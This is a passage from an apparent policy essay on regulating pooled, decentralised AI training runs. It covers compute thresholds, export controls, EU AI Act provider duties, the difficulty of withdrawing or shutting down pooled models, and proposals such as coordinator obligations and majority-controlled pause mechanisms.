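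Whether a government could regulate a pool depends on how the pool is organised. Kryś and colleagues point out that most networks have some central element, such as a server that combines everyone's updates or an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. A government can regulate either. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants would coordinate among themselves and check one another's work, so there would be no central element to regulate.

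Kryś and colleagues expect pooled training to weaken three kinds of control. Compute thresholds work only if someone can add up the computing used in the whole run, which is difficult when several cloud companies each see one part. Training is harder to detect when it no longer needs one large site. Shutting down a model requires an operator who can be ordered to do it, and a pooled network may not have one. Identity checks on cloud customers and information sharing between cloud companies would help with the first two problems, but Kryś and colleagues think work on these measures is moving too slowly.

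They expect export controls to hold, because the new methods reduce the traffic between chips but not the number of chips a run needs. The evidence on quality supports this, since a pool seems to need somewhat more computation than a data centre to train an equally good model. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could also cover the fast links inside servers and the speed of GPU memory. But export controls only restrict which countries get new chips, so they don't affect what people in the United States or Europe do with the cards they own.

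*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who is more sceptical. He argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. This is a good argument against policing every small training run, but a much weaker one against rules for the largest runs, which need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers.

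Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in pooling, which could spread power, draw on private data and let countries cooperate on a model without sending data across borders. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but recommend looking at marginal risk, the danger that pooled models would add to what people can already do by other means. This risk is now small, because anyone can download open-weight models far better than any pool has trained. It would grow if companies stopped releasing them.

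### How far current runs are from the thresholds

In 2025 Transformer judged that the problem was not yet pressing, because few companies own enough hardware for a frontier run, cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use, and the sites and cables for such a run are too big to build in secret. These reasons apply to frontier models. For smaller models, Epoch AI argues that if rules can be enforced only at large data centres, they cannot reach any model that a pool is able to train. How much this matters depends on how capable those models could become.

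Pooled training runs have so far been well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and Pluralis-8B, which relied mostly on consumer GPUs, about a three-hundredth. Covenant-72B also used hardware that regulators can trace, about 160 bought or rented B200s, which are expensive and come from one manufacturer. Their combined score under the American rule would be 5.8 million, about half the limit, even if they had all been running in linked data centres for a Chinese company.

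Pooled runs are much closer to the EU threshold than to the frontier, however. At the speed and price estimated for Covenant-72B, reaching the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly 290 servers with eight B200s each, rented for 100 days at a total cost of about $34 million. Doing the same computation in the same time would take about 35,000 RTX 4090s at 20% utilisation, if the problems of memory and traffic were solved. If pooled runs kept growing fivefold per year, one would cross the threshold in early 2028. The largest company runs would still be thousands of times bigger if they grew at the same rate. Pools could therefore become a concern for regulators long before they took any power away from the largest companies.

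Models trained below a fixed compute threshold also become more capable each year. Epoch expects pooled models to stay fairly close to the frontier in ability despite their smaller runs, because better methods and hardware let developers do more with the same resources. MoE designs also allow larger models to stay below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, took a third of 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while a dense model with as many total parameters would have taken six times 10²⁵ on the same text. Raising the threshold, as the EU's critics want, would focus attention on the most advanced models but let pools use more compute without crossing it. The Commission's power to designate individual models is a better solution, provided that it notices them in time.

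Pooled training runs may be easier to notice than the discussion of detection suggests. A pool open to strangers has to advertise, publish its software and explain how to join, and officials can read all of that or take part themselves. Pluralis has a public dashboard. A secret pool would have to do without the thousands of volunteers who are supposed to make pooling powerful. With permissionless training, it is harder to find someone to hold responsible than to notice the run.

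Reinforcement learning could cause trouble for regulators sooner than pretraining, because it suits modest machines with slow connections. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies an existing model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. A pool could improve an open-weight model considerably with less than that, and nobody would take on a provider's duties for the new version. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and says it may change its approach.

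### Who would be the responsible developer

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is the person, company or "other body" that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when several individuals or organisations develop a model for a collaborative, the coordinator is usually the provider, but the collaborative itself might be, and the Commission would decide case by case. A provider outside the EU has the same duties and must appoint a representative inside it.

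In the pooled training runs so far, a regulator would probably still know which company to contact, even though outsiders supplied computing power. Covenant AI designed Covenant-72B and released it under its own name. Pluralis chose the model and the training text for Pluralis-8B and controlled who could join the run.

The law would be much harder to apply to a run without such a company. Suppose the reward system behind Covenant-72B kept attracting contributors after its founders left, and those contributors trained a new model. The Commission could call them a collaborative, but it might find no address, no bank account and no turnover from which to calculate a fine. It could instead pursue individual contributors, but it would be unfair to hold someone who lent one gaming card for a month liable for everything the model does. That person did not choose the training data, has never seen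 the whole model and could not test it. Such liability would probably also end volunteer computing for harmless projects.

Even a willing coordinator would struggle with some of the duties. Every provider has to summarise its training content, but Gauntlet lets contributors add text that nobody else sees. A provider must report when a run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but Covenant AI could only estimate how many tokens its participants had processed. Above that threshold, the provider would also have to secure the physical infrastructure, which for a pool of home GPUs would be spread across thousands of people's homes.

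The European Commission exempts models below the systemic-risk threshold from most documentation duties if they have a free licence, public weights and no charge for access. A model like the one Pluralis wants to build would not qualify, because its weights would be hidden and its users would pay. The full duties of a commercial provider would apply, but there might be no provider to carry them out.

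### Correcting or withdrawing a model

When a company finds a dangerous fault in a model that runs only on its own servers, it can replace the model for all users or switch it off. Lawmakers want the power to order this, but such orders work only if someone can carry them out. Senator John Kennedy was due to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

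A pooled model with public weights is as hard to withdraw as any other open-weight release. The coordinator can publish a corrected version and websites can remove the old one, but people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. A government could still limit large-scale use, which takes data-centre hardware, but this would protect less against a small group, since a single server can now run DeepSeek-V3 at the speed of a cloud service.

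A model with hidden weights could be easier or harder to withdraw than an open-weight model, depending on who runs the network. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so it could have stopped the other contributors from using the model by switching off those machines. This arrangement gives a regulator more control than it has over an open-weight model. If the contributors ran every stage and no member was essential, Long's shutdown problem would arise. Correcting the model would then require the agreement of enough participants to replace every copy of the affected layers, and those who earned money from the model might refuse. No pool has reached that point yet, and whether one does depends partly on how its designers build it.

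### What governments could regulate instead

Governments could focus more on regulating how people use models. The law can hold a hospital or bank responsible for the results of using a pooled model, regardless of who trained it. The EU guidelines already include a similar rule: if a model's developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that still builds the model into a product sold there counts as the model's provider. Such rules can work for businesses with customers and assets, but they do little about a criminal who runs a private copy. Governments would have to rely on ordinary criminal law in that case.

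Controlling chips remains the most practical way to regulate very large training runs, because few companies make them and even pools need them. Chip controls would work poorly against smaller pools, since a register of every gaming card would burden millions of people and reveal little about what they were computing. Matching a leading data centre would take millions of gaming cards, so governments can reasonably concentrate on data-centre chips for now.

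The organisations that coordinate pooled training are the easiest to regulate, since every large run so far has had one. A government could require them to keep records of a run, retain the ability to stop it and test the model before release. These duties would need to be affordable for a start-up or a university. Overly heavy duties would give developers a reason to build networks without a coordinator, and regulators should fear such networks most. Kryś and colleagues also call for research on making society more resilient, so that less depends on keeping capable models away from people who would misuse them.

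### Dispersing power without losing oversight

Advocates of pooling object that oversight has its own dangers. Rules that work best with only a few developers give governments a reason to keep the number small, and a government that can switch off any model can switch off the ones its critics depend on. If a few companies or officials misused AI, independently trained models would give everyone else an alternative, which is a safeguard that rules based on computing power do not provide.

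If the members of a pool can ignore a censor's order, they can also ignore a justified safety order. This hardly matters at the level pools have reached, because better models are freely available. Heavy regulation of such runs would sacrifice the benefits of independent research for very little safety. But if a model could, for example, give serious help to someone planning a biological attack, wider ownership would not make up for being unable to stop it.

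Members of a pool could agree in advance to let a large majority, or several independent trustees acting together, pause the model, and could build that power into the software. No single company or official could then decide alone whether to pause it, but a regulator or court would still have somebody to address. The pool would have to check members' identities, since otherwise one owner could pose as a majority, so it could no longer be permissionless.
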